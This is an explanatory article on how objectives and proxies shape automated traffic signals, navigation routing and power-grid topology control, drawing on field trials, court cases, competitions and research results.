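The first, Reward Inference, runs several trial policies, uses their scores to estimate the weights, and trains a new policy on the estimate. The second trains policies on a fixed list of weightings and keeps the one with the best score. The third searches for good weights, using earlier results to choose which to try next. None of them can train directly on carbon dioxide, because the training simulator cannot calculate it, so they would have to rely on proxies even with perfect estimates of the weights.

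Al Rafi and colleagues report that only Reward Inference improved on the original policy overall, and that the other two methods did worse than making no change. They see this as part of a pattern in which remedies work best when they estimate what has changed. But Reward Inference can also keep the original policy if none of its new ones scores better, while the other two must always replace it. Its score matched the original policy's to three decimal places in 38 of 80 tests, including 33 of the 40 on networks with several junctions.

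On single junctions, Reward Inference usually found a new policy, but one of the other two methods scored higher in 19 of the 40 tests. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from the option of changing nothing. Any method could sensibly be given that option, so the advantage is weak evidence that estimating the weights helps. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

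A better score sometimes came with worse traffic. On a network of seven junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, Reward Inference improved the emissions score and cut total carbon dioxide by 21%. But 26% fewer cars completed their journeys, so emissions per completed journey rose by about 6%. The average journey time also rose, from 83 seconds to 130.

The safety objective had a similar flaw. The researchers trained a reference policy directly on each hidden objective to estimate the best achievable score. On three networks, the reference policy for safety roughly halved the number of cars that got through. At one junction in Cologne, the number fell from 1,994 to 1,001 an hour, and the average journey lengthened from 55 seconds to over six minutes. The safety score still improved from −0.78 to −0.36, because cars that hardly move rarely come close to crashing. At a junction in Hangzhou, the reference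 policy also halved traffic, yet it scored slightly worse than a policy from Reward Inference that let nearly all the cars through.

The researchers did catch one such flaw, in an early version of their fairness objective. They measured unfairness as

φ = max |Cᵢ − Cⱼ|,

where Cᵢ is the number of cars that have left approach i so far, and the comparison covers only approaches where cars are waiting. In gridlock, hardly any cars leave from any direction, so the difference is close to zero. A gridlocked policy scored better than one that shared the green time fairly. The researchers corrected this by adding the cost of waiting, which is far larger in gridlock.

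The corrected objective still defines fairness as letting equal numbers of cars through on each road. At the invented junction above, 70 cars pass on the main road and 10 on the side street in each cycle under the 80-second limit on waiting. The measured unfairness therefore grows every cycle, even though nobody on the side street waits for long. A different definition, such as equal waiting times, would lead to a different policy.

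### Who chooses the weights

The three methods try to recover weights that somebody has already chosen. In a city, people have to choose the weights, and their priorities differ from street to street. Stevanovic told Scientific American that traffic engineers may have five different goals in a single hour. For example, they may want to slow cars near a school or keep a bus on time.

The engineers who approve a city's signal timings often decide whose delay counts. Google's Green Light recommends changes to traffic lights, but Transport for Greater Manchester said that its engineers often ignored the recommendations because they had deliberately set many lights to favour buses or to discourage commuters from driving through residential areas. Seattle's transport department tried one recommendation and reversed it because it brought no net benefit. Neither agency needed to express its priorities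 as numerical weights, because a person could reject a bad suggestion. A controller that changes the lights by itself would need those priorities in its reward or constraints.

The choice can also become an election issue. Vancouver began a free Green Light pilot in July 2026, and Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* also mentions a mayoral candidate's $200 million plan for coordinated signals. The plan would give buses priority, which a program that only reduces car stops would not do.

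Officials started from other priorities at a junction in Beijing's Xicheng district. They widened the cycle lane, removed a lane that ran against the traffic and improved the signals for left turns. The Beijing news site 京报网 reports in *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) that crashes fell by 30%, traffic violations by 22.7% and traffic complaints to the city's hotline by 23%, while bicycles and other non-motorised traffic moved 50% more efficiently. The same report covers a nearby trial of AI-controlled signals but gives no such figures for it.

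### What the live systems learn

Green Light uses machine learning to infer how existing lights are timed from where drivers using Google Maps slow down and stop. It then looks for improvements, such as moving a few seconds of green from one street to another, and city engineers decide whether to apply them. It learns a model of traffic and produces a new timetable, not a policy that responds to each car. Its only objective is to reduce the number of times private vehicles stop. Google chose its test junctions to avoid bus lanes, bike lanes and busy pedestrian crossings. This limits the harm from the narrow objective, but the results may not apply to junctions where many people walk.

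Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, began controlling nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood in 2012. It predicts when vehicles will arrive at each junction, calculates a schedule of green lights and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading towards them. Its method is closer to predictive control than to a learned policy.

Beijing expanded several traffic-light systems in 2026. In Chaoyang district, software has controlled the lights at 62 junctions since June, using navigation data, roadside video and maps. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) quotes the contractor's description of five cooperating agents that diagnose congestion, work out new timings, apply them and evaluate the results. The description doesn't make clear how much of this the software learned from data and how much follows rules written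 by engineers.

北京日报's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that an AI model in Haidian district analyses traffic at 19 junctions, produces about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, and can extend a green light by 1 to 15 seconds.

The navigation company Amap launched a third system on 16 November, at nearly 100 junctions on minor roads. It forecasts traffic and suggests timings, which traffic managers apply. *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (人民網日本語版, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, 2026) illustrates the system's timing rule with a 100-second cycle. If 80% of the traffic runs east–west and 20% north–south, the directions get 80 and 20 seconds of green. This rule would still give a quiet side street some green time, but it doesn't account for how many people are waiting to cross.

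### Who measured the results

| System | Reported change | Who measured it | Compared with | Result for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light, early tests | Up to 30% fewer stops | Google | Earlier timings | None |
| Green Light, Boston | 13.5% less delay, 20% fewer stops | INRIX, working with the city | Earlier timings | None |
| Surtrac, East Liberty | Over 25% better travel time, speed, stops and waiting | Pilot test of the developers' system | Earlier signals | None |
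| Chaoyang | At least 15% less delay at main junctions | Not named | Before the system | None |
| Haidian, 13 junctions | 21% higher speed, congestion index 19% lower | Not named | Before the system | None, although cameras detect them |
| Amap | 19.4% less time stopped | Not named | Before the system | None |

Boston's figures are the most useful in the table because they are averages, whereas Google's early figure is a maximum, and because INRIX, a traffic analytics company, did not build the system. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* says that the city has applied recommendations at 114 junctions, and the averages cover those retimed in the second phase. Google's claim of up to 10% lower emissions is weaker evidence because the company modelled the emissions, as its *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions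 using AI* explains.

A new system can also seem better than it is if the earlier timings it is compared with were poor. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan tested a similar tool in Birmingham, Michigan, and recorded up to 20% less time and 30% fewer stops at junctions. He put little weight on these figures because the town's lights ran on a fixed timetable that nobody had updated recently. An engineer with new traffic counts might have achieved part of the improvement without AI. A fairer test would alternate the new system with an updated timetable, as engineers did with the cooling controllers.

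The reported improvement also depends on which trips are measured. A driver who went the full length of Chaoyang Road and back outside rush hour used to stop 18 or 19 times and now stops seven or eight times, a reduction of more than half. Across main roads with coordinated lights, stops fell by 25.2%. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers only one road outside rush hour.

*Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a summary from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that in Tongzhou, another Beijing district, vehicle speeds rose by 15.6% and travel times on major roads fell by 32.5%. The two figures probably cover different roads or periods, because a 15.6% increase in speed would reduce travel time for the same journeys by only 13.5%.

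Several cities use vehicle speed as their main measure of success. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026), local police credit an AI model at 360 junctions with raising average speeds by 12.9%. Average speed can rise because cars stop less often or because drivers go faster between lights, and the average alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Faster driving between lights makes the street more dangerous for anyone crossing it.

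Live systems also depend on their sensors, as the simulated failure in Bullhead City illustrates. A commentary in the Beijing News (新京报), *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), praises the Chaoyang system but calls for plans to return to manual control if equipment or networks fail.

### People waiting to cross

When Pittsburgh planned to extend Surtrac to streets near its universities, residents raised concerns about pedestrians, who would have to press a button and wait for a walk signal. One person quoted in The Pitt News' *traffic signals get smart* thought this encouraged people to cross against the lights. A student expected her 15-minute walk to class to take longer. These are opinions, and the pilot's figures could not confirm or refute them, because the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* reports only vehicle travel, on 12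 routes through the pilot area.

Stan Caldwell, who directed Carnegie Mellon University's transport research centre, told TribLive that researchers were still working on how to make signals respond to pedestrians and bicycles. The university now describes Surtrac as sensing both, but the controller also needs an objective that rewards shortening pedestrians' and cyclists' waits.

The Haidian system has the same gap. It tracks pedestrians with cameras and includes them in a digital model of each junction, but *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) describes its benefits as less waiting for vehicles and more traffic through the junction. The district could use the same cameras to record how long people wait to cross, and publish the result alongside vehicle speed.

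## Route guidance and traffic moved onto other streets

Navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze influence which streets drivers use, and therefore which residents have to live with the traffic, whereas a traffic light affects only the drivers who reach it.

A navigation service stores the road network as segments joined at junctions. It estimates how long each segment will take from past and current traffic, then searches for the route with the shortest total time. This is another system in which the forecasts come from data and people write the rule for using them.

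Navigation services use different rules to choose routes. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) report that TomTom, for example, offers one option for the shortest time and another that balances time against fuel. The companies do not publish their algorithms, but Cornacchia and colleagues assume that each service picks the best route for the individual driver, because no service can force drivers to follow a plan that mainly helps others.

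### Why the fastest route for each driver can slow everyone

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two places. One always takes an hour. The other is shorter but narrow, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so every driver chooses it, and the trip then takes everyone an hour.

If the drivers divided themselves between the roads, the average journey in hours would be

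x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1.

The average journey time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour, or 45 minutes. Half the drivers take 30 minutes and the other half take 60. Nobody has a longer journey than before, but the split does not last, because anyone on the slow road could save almost half an hour by switching. Researchers call it selfish routing when each driver chooses the fastest route for themselves. They call the ratio of the resulting average time to the lowest possible average, here 60/45 = 4/3, the price of anarchy.

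Each driver ignores the delay they cause everyone else. When a share x of drivers is already on the narrow road, one more driver spends x hours on it and adds a total of x hours to the others' journeys. A service could include some of that delay by treating the narrow road as if it took x + wx hours, where w is the weight it gives other people's time. Drivers would then use the narrow road only until x + wx = 1.

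| Weight w | Share on the narrow road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes |
| 0.25 | 80% | 50.4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 67% | 46.7 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes |

Half the full weight achieves almost 90% of the possible saving. Çolak, Lima and González reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*. In their model of centralised routing, moderate concern for the common good was enough to save significant time.

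The delay caused by selfish routing depends on how sharply travel time rises with traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) explains that the ratio of average travel time under selfish routing to the best possible average cannot exceed 4/3 if travel time rises linearly with traffic. If the narrow road took x⁴ hours instead, where x is the share of drivers using it, everyone would still spend an hour on it, but the best split would average about 28 minutes. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) shows that the ratio has no upper limit as the curve gets steeper. The ratio may be much lower in real cities. An upper estimate for Singapore put it between 1.11 and 1.22, and the true figure is probably lower.

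A new shortcut can also slow everyone down. In an example from the mathematician Dietrich Braess, drivers choose between two routes. Each has a wide road that takes 1 hour and a narrow road that takes x hours, where x is the share of all drivers using it. Drivers split evenly, and everyone takes 1.5 hours. If an instant link then lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones, everyone takes it, both narrow roads fill up, and the journey takes 2 hours. An app that tells drivers about a little-known side street could have the same effect as building the link.

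Live route advice can also make traffic unstable. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) describes a model in which drivers keep switching between highways as each becomes congested in turn. As a remedy, it proposes controlling how quickly drivers react to congestion.

Drivers tried to choose the fastest route for themselves long before they had phones, but many did not know which route that was. Guidance can therefore improve on the choices of uninformed drivers and still fall well short of the best division of traffic between routes.

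### What travel time leaves out

Suppose 300 drivers each save four minutes by using a street with 40 houses. Together they save 20 hours, and the app may have predicted every journey correctly. Residents have to put up with the noise and fumes, and wait to back out of their driveways. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) also lists road repairs, danger outside schools and traffic jams that block access to hospitals as effects of rerouted traffic.

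When route guidance moves traffic onto other streets, it displaces harm because its objective covers the driver's journey but not the effect on those streets. This is a scope error, not gaming, and more accurate forecasts would not help. A few drivers on a side street may bother nobody, but Gilbert and colleagues use Los Gatos, California, as an example of a shortcut prediction that causes problems when many drivers follow it.

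### Los Gatos: beach traffic

Los Gatos lies beside Highway 17, which people use to reach the beaches at Santa Cruz. *Study Session to Discuss Traffic Alleviation Measures* (Prevetti, 2017) gives the best measurements, which are of the highway itself on a busy Saturday that July. As traffic approached 3,800 vehicles an hour, speeds fell sharply, and the flow then dropped to as few as 2,400. The loss of 1,400 vehicles an hour roughly matched the number of cars entering the highway from a local road, Highway 9. These figures are good evidence of an overflow, but they do not distinguish drivers following an app from those who already knew the way.

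The evidence about apps comes from town staff who watched the streets. Morley (2018), in *Discuss the Dynamics of the Summer of 2018 Cut Through Traffic*, describes a regular pattern. At about 10:30 a.m., the highway became slow enough for apps to send drivers onto the town's main roads. Towards noon those roads filled up too, and drivers moved onto residential streets. At 2 p.m. one Saturday, traffic on one of these streets vanished "as if someone had flipped a switch". The timing fits how apps work, but drivers who could see the queue might have done much the same.

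Morley estimated that traffic affected residential streets for only 20 to 25 hours over the summer. A new complaints line received 84 messages, 10 of them from one person. The police issued about 300 warnings and citations for blocking junctions, but maintained their response times for urgent calls. Evidence about local business is anecdotal. In emails published by the Town of Los Gatos (2018), one restaurant claimed to lose $3,000 to $4,000 in sales over a weekend when the shortcut was open.

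Los Gatos's remedies often moved the problem elsewhere. In 2016, the town closed a popular on-ramp over the July 4 holiday and the following weekend (NBC Bay Area, *Los Gatos Officials Blocking Popular Santa Cruz Avenue Shortcut*, 2016). In *Cut-Through Traffic Project*, Morley (2017) asked for $300,000 from the town's reserves for measures the next summer, including another closure. The town later said that the closure had pushed traffic onto streets on the east side and made it harder to drive downtown. In 2018, staff banned turns into one residential street, but the ban inconvenienced its residents, and heavy through traffic returned when staff lifted it.

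The town also asked the map companies to reclassify some streets as purely residential. Waze made changes, though its position was that public roads are for everyone. Apple and Google acknowledged the request, but staff saw Google Maps continue to send drivers down those streets. The town attorney advised against suing because a case could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and the companies might claim immunity under a federal law that protects online services that publish information from others. Staff instead drafted a change to California law that would let local authorities prohibit anyone from directing vehicles onto a road in a way that conflicts with its official classification. A town could then impose, as a constraint on routing, what the objective leaves out.

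### Leonia: a ban that worked through the map

Leonia, New Jersey, is about a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York. Its police chief, Tom Rowe, blamed navigation apps for regularly steering thousands of cars a day into the town, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets* (Rojc, 2018) reported that some residents could not leave their driveways.

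In January 2018, the borough banned through traffic from most of its streets during rush hours. Drivers who broke the ban faced a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail. Rowe also persuaded navigation companies to mark about 60 streets as closed, which worked, according to the Daily Voice. The markings may also have kept customers away. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) describes how local businesses soon complained that they were losing customers.

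A commuter sued, and the state joined the case. In August 2018, a judge struck down the rules because they affected a state road and the state's transport department had not approved them (*Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Bariso 2018). The borough had to take down its signs and notify Waze and other apps, CBS News reported. Leonia passed new rules and won a reprieve in 2020, when an appeals court found that the department had not investigated them properly. But the department rejected them again, and Leonia lost its final appeal in 2022 (*In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*, Superior Court of New Jersey).

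The department told the court that its traffic counts did not show that drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge were causing Leonia's rush-hour problems. That contradicts the police chief's account. But the court deferred to the department's expertise and did not assess the counts itself. Leonia argued that three years of traffic counts supported its rules. It also relied on a 1998 report, so the complaint predates the apps.

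Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, suggested in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018) that Leonia could narrow its streets and make some of them one-way. The shortcut would then take longer, and apps would stop recommending it. The apps could keep minimising travel time, but the changes would also slow down residents.

### When guidance saves time and fuel

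*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Among users whom the app sent a different way, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The researchers worked at Google. Their traffic data came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter, and they expected larger savings as congestion returned.

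Cornacchia and colleagues found that the effect of route guidance on emissions depends on how many drivers follow it. They simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from several services, and varied the share of drivers who used them from none to all. The other drivers took the fastest route, with some random errors. In light traffic, guidance usually cut emissions. In heavy traffic, it often cut them most when only some drivers used it. When every driver in Rome followed Bing Maps, emissions per vehicle were 9.1% higher than with no guidance. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22% at full adoption.

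Guidance also concentrated traffic on highways and other major roads, whose share of emissions in Florence rose from 18% to 36%. This seems to conflict with the complaints from Los Gatos and Leonia, perhaps because the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, so their simulated drivers could not respond to the jams that formed. A live service would divert some drivers around those jams, possibly onto small streets.

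Optimising each route for fuel did not solve the problem. TomTom's fuel-saving option followed much the same pattern as the others, because drivers who all choose the same efficient road can still block it. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) notes that fuel-saving routes also tend to take longer. *Routing Around the Queue* (2026) simulated drivers who could avoid a congested road by using a bypass that was 6% longer. The bypass produced a 3.28% saving across the whole fleet in heavy traffic and no measurable saving in light traffic.

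Google says 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025. That figure shows how widely people use the feature, but not how much fuel the country saved.

### A live test of system-wide routing

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the strongest field evidence, an experiment that Google ran in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments that were often congested and added a penalty to them in the routing algorithm, much like the weight w in Pigou's example. This made Google Maps more likely to suggest other routes with similar travel times and types of road. Over six months, the researchers alternated between the new and ordinary routing from day to day, as engineers did in the cooling trials.

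The change altered the recommendations for fewer than 2% of observed trips. Median speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments, and fuel use per distance fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. The 0.35% gain saves only about six seconds on a half-hour drive, but people who were not using the app also benefited, and hardly anyone had to take a noticeably slower route.

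In Atlanta, the new routing moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which received a small increase. The preference for similar types of road should have kept most of these drivers off residential streets. Arora and Kreidieh report speed, travel time and emissions, but not noise or crashes on the roads that gained traffic. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) counts more evenly distributed traffic as a success in its simulation of New York, although this may mean more traffic for people who live on quiet streets.

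### Do faster roads attract more trips?

When driving becomes easier, people may drive further or more often. Planners call this induced demand and usually apply the term to new road capacity. Klayko (2015), in *Reducing congestion*, uses Houston's 23-lane Katy Freeway as an example. Prevetti warned that a wider Highway 17 might also fill up over time, so a project meant to keep beach traffic out of Los Gatos could attract more of it.

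Better routing could have a similar effect, since it gets more use out of the existing roads. Google's experiment was poorly suited to detecting this. People do not move house or change their commute because traffic was slightly faster on alternate days, and any habits they did change would affect both kinds of day. The fuel saving is also small. If fuel use per mile falls by 0.5%, about 0.5% more driving cancels it out.

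Research on self-driving cars, which also make travel easier, offers some indirect evidence. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a review of 195 estimates, which averaged a 5.95% increase in miles driven. These are not measurements of today's traffic, and a route that saves a few seconds should add far less driving than a car that drives itself. Some of the extra trips would be worth having, especially for people who cannot drive now.

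Navigation services can also discourage driving. Google estimates that suggestions to walk or take public transport replaced more than 188,000 car trips in Brazil in September 2025. Researchers could test whether system-wide routing adds or removes trips overall by running it for a year or more in some cities and comparing the total distance driven there with that in similar cities without it.

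## Running a power grid: exact physics and rare disasters

A power grid is easier to simulate than a city's traffic. Electricity follows known physical laws, so engineers can calculate where it will flow after somebody opens a switch, whereas navigation services have to guess how drivers will respond to advice. The grid's physical limits are also easy to write down. But its worst failure, a large blackout, is so rare that engineers can learn little from even ten years of records about whether a new controller has made one more likely.

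### What operators control

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the regions that use it. Its lines meet at substations. Operators adjust generation, voltage and topology (which lines connect where).

Generation has to match demand at every moment, so to relieve an overloaded line, operators can pay one power station to produce less and another, elsewhere, to produce more. Engineers call this redispatch, and it is expensive. Managing congestion cost Germany €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026).

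Operators have to keep voltage within a safe range. They do this by changing generator and transformer settings and by using devices that supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work.

Operators can change the grid's topology by disconnecting a line or splitting a substation. The lines, generators and customers at a substation attach to metal bars called busbars. If operators separate two busbars, the substation behaves like two, and power takes different paths through the grid. This costs almost nothing because it uses existing circuit breakers. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) note in *Power Grid Topology Control* that these breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations.

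Choosing a power grid's layout is difficult because there are so many possibilities. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) counted about 390 billion for a test grid with only 14 substations.

### Surviving the loss of any one component

Every line has a thermal limit. If it carries too much power, it heats up and may sag dangerously close to the ground. Operators have to keep all lines within their limits and make sure they would all stay within them if any one component failed. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a grid with N components has to work with N − 1.

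Suppose, with invented numbers, that three identical lines connect a group of wind farms to a city. Each can carry 100 MW, and together they carry 240 MW, or 80 MW each, so none is overloaded. But if one line fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each, and they may then disconnect as well. A single fault can black out a city this way. To obey the rule, operators must keep the total to 200 MW, which two lines can carry, although all three could carry 300 MW.

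In symbols, let f(e, o) be the flow on line e after outage o, and let L(e) be the line's limit. The rule is

max over o of |f(e, o)| ≤ L(e), for every line e.

Westerbeck and colleagues take the worst flow on each line and add up how far these flows exceed the limits. In the example, each line exceeds its limit by 20 MW at worst, so the total is 60 MW. They use this total as a proxy for the cost of redispatch. The proxy is imperfect because a small overload might need an expensive power station to relieve it, while a larger one might have a cheap remedy.

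These limits are easy to write down because they come from the properties of the equipment and the equations of power flow. The cooling engineers, by contrast, had to draw up 83 limits that nobody had listed before. Software can also test thousands of grid outages without waiting for them to happen.

Operators' practical requirements are less obvious. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed grid layouts to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints, such as limits on the number of switching actions and coordination with neighbouring grids.

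### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning for topology control. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the rules and the entries.

The competitions take place in a simulator, which since 2020 has been the free program Grid2Op. It advances in five-minute steps. At each step, an agent can reconfigure one substation and switch one line, and in later competitions it can also change generation. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and the game ends if any generator or group of customers loses its connection. The simulator handles voltage and balances supply with demand, so the agents do only part of an operator's job.

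| Competition | Substations | New difficulty | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Running the grid for a month by switching alone | Reinforcement learning (two winners) |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | Reinforcement learning that evaluates the layout after each action |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | An opponent that disconnects lines; more renewable energy | A neural network that proposes actions for a simulation to compare |
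| 2021 | 36 | Warning a human operator of trouble | A similar network with hand-written rules |
| 2022 | 118 | 40% renewable energy, and batteries | AlphaZero, which searches through sequences of actions |

Organisers repeated the 2022 task in 2023. Van der Sar and colleagues name a reinforcement-learning entry from the company La Javaness as the winner, but TU Delft's prize-session programme, *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), lists the team BYZ-UCSC first. The two sources may refer to separate contests.

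The official score runs from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, finishing safely scores 80, and the last 20 points are for reducing energy losses. The 2021 competition also gave agents credit for raising an alarm shortly before a failure, and more credit if they identified the right area. It limited how often agents could raise the alarm, since they could otherwise have earned this credit by raising it constantly.

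No winning entry relied on learning alone. All the solutions that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed also used hand-written rules, such as doing nothing until a line is close to its limit. The entries that came second and third in 2022 used no learning. They simulated many actions and chose the one that left the most heavily loaded line with the most spare capacity.

Van der Sar and colleagues tested this kind of one-step search against reinforcement learning on the 14-substation grid, in scenarios lasting four weeks:

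| Controller | Time survived without attacks | Time survived with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| One-step search | 100% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% |

The search was more reliable, but it took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for the learned policy. The difference in speed matters more on larger grids, where the search has far more actions to simulate.

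Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, improved the learned result on a 14-substation grid. Their version of AlphaZero survived 98.4% of the time when the grid was not attacked, but it needed about 40 million training steps, while the best simpler agent needed about 100,000. Van der Sar and colleagues had already reached 100% with one-step search, although the two tests used different settings. Zetto and colleagues suggest that success in grid control may depend more on search and physics than on the learned policy.

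### What different rewards taught the agents

The competition score arrives only at the end of a scenario, which makes it slow to learn from. Most entrants therefore trained their agents on a reward for each five-minute step. A common choice favours spare capacity:

r = Σ [1 − (F/L)²], summed over the lines that are within their limits.

F is the flow on a line and L is its limit. An overloaded line adds nothing, however large the overload. Suppose an agent can choose between two layouts of a three-line grid. In one, every line runs at 90% of its limit. In the other, one line runs at 110% and the other two at 70%. The rewards are:

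- all three lines at 90%: 3 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.57
- one line overloaded: 0 + 2 × (1 − 0.49) = 1.02

The overloaded layout earns a higher immediate reward, although it could soon lead to a blackout. An agent that looks far enough ahead may still learn to avoid it. Another common reward depends only on the most heavily loaded line. If ρ is that line's load as a fraction of its limit, the reward is 2 − ρ when ρ is below 0.95 and 2 − 2ρ otherwise. This gives the safe layout 1.1 and the overloaded one −0.2.

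The choice of reward sometimes made little difference. Van der Sar and colleagues trained the same algorithm with six rewards, and the agents survived between 84% and 89% of the time without attacks. When they trained the agents with attacks and tested them without any, survival varied more, from 45% to 74%. A reward with a large bonus for finishing and a large penalty for failing gave the best result in the first comparison and the worst in the second.

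Zetto and colleagues found a much stronger effect with AlphaZero. The agent lasted an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps when it earned one point for each step survived. It lasted 6,705 with a reward based on energy losses, although that version also had less training. It lasted only 4,484 with a weighted mixture of operating costs, overloads, spare capacity and closeness to the standard layout.

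They explain that the mixture gives the agent conflicting goals. If the first few steps of a sequence raise the load on some lines, the agent may abandon it, even though the full sequence would save the grid. The survival reward also suits this algorithm, which chooses the action that leads to the longest survival in its search.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. On a five-substation grid with up to two line outages a day, agents rewarded only for spare capacity survived 58.6% of the time. Agents also rewarded for switching less and staying close to the standard layout survived 97.7% of the time. The spare-capacity reward had the flaw described above, so the extra terms may have helped by discouraging risky layouts.

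However, the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the researchers tested on only two scenarios and chose, from several multi-objective policies, the one that survived longest. The spare-capacity agents also did better with up to four outages a day than with up to two, which suggests that chance affected the results. Adding objectives to a reward can help or harm, depending on what the original reward leaves out and how the agent searches.

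### A yearly saving against a rare blackout

Suppose a new policy saves €10 million a year in redispatch but adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a blackout that would cost €1 billion. The added risk costs an average of €10 million a year (0.01 × €1 billion), which cancels the saving.

Ten years of data will probably give a different impression. The chance that the added risk causes no blackout in that time is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and in that case the records would show savings of €100 million and no extra losses. In the other 10% of cases, at least one extra blackout leaves the operator €900 million or more worse off. If ten operators each adopted the policy on separate grids, about nine would probably conclude that it had worked well.

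If the yearly risk of a disaster rose from exactly 1% to 2%, engineers would need more than 800 years of records for a good chance of detecting the change. A controller that learns from historical costs has the same difficulty.

The N-1 rule gives engineers a much faster signal, because software can check every few minutes which single failures the grid would not survive. If the policy saves money by leaving the grid vulnerable to more of these failures, engineers may notice within days.

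But the number of breaches is itself a proxy for the risk of a blackout. It leaves out most combinations of failures, and it is only as accurate as the model behind it. The topology search that Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut developed, for example, checks flows after an outage but leaves operators to check whether the grid remains stable in the moments after a disturbance. The researchers also warn that many switching actions can reduce redispatch but make the grid less secure. They found it difficult to put a price on this risk, so their software offers operators options ranging from a few switching actions to many.

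Researchers can also make rare failures common in a simulator, as the competitions did with the opponent. This lets an agent practise on disasters without harming anyone, but somebody has to choose which disasters to include and how often they happen. On the 14-substation grid that de Mol and colleagues used, the opponent could attack only four lines, and each four-hour attack was followed by a twelve-hour break. An agent could train against thousands of these attacks and still be unprepared for the loss of a different line.

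Training with frequent attacks can also make an agent worse at ordinary operation. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, training with attacks raised survival under attack by only one percentage point and lowered survival without attacks by 29 points. No controller completed a single four-week scenario under attack. The frequency of simulated disasters works much like a weight in the reward, because it determines how much normal performance the agent gives up to prepare for them.

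### What control rooms use

The best-documented tool in a real control room gives advice and does not use a learned policy. TenneT, which operates the Dutch transmission grid, developed GridOptions to suggest layouts for the following day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it works:

1. It calculates approximate flows for every permitted layout, at each time of day and after each possible outage.
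2. It keeps a set of layouts that stay within the limits for as long as possible.
3. It draws many random sets of weights for five objectives, which cover line loads and the amount of switching, and finds the best daily plan for each set.
4. It selects 20 to 30 varied plans, checks them with a more exact model and shows them to the operators, who make the choice.

Because the weights are random, nobody has to decide in advance how much extra switching to accept for a lower line load. Operators can compare the plans using information the software did not have.

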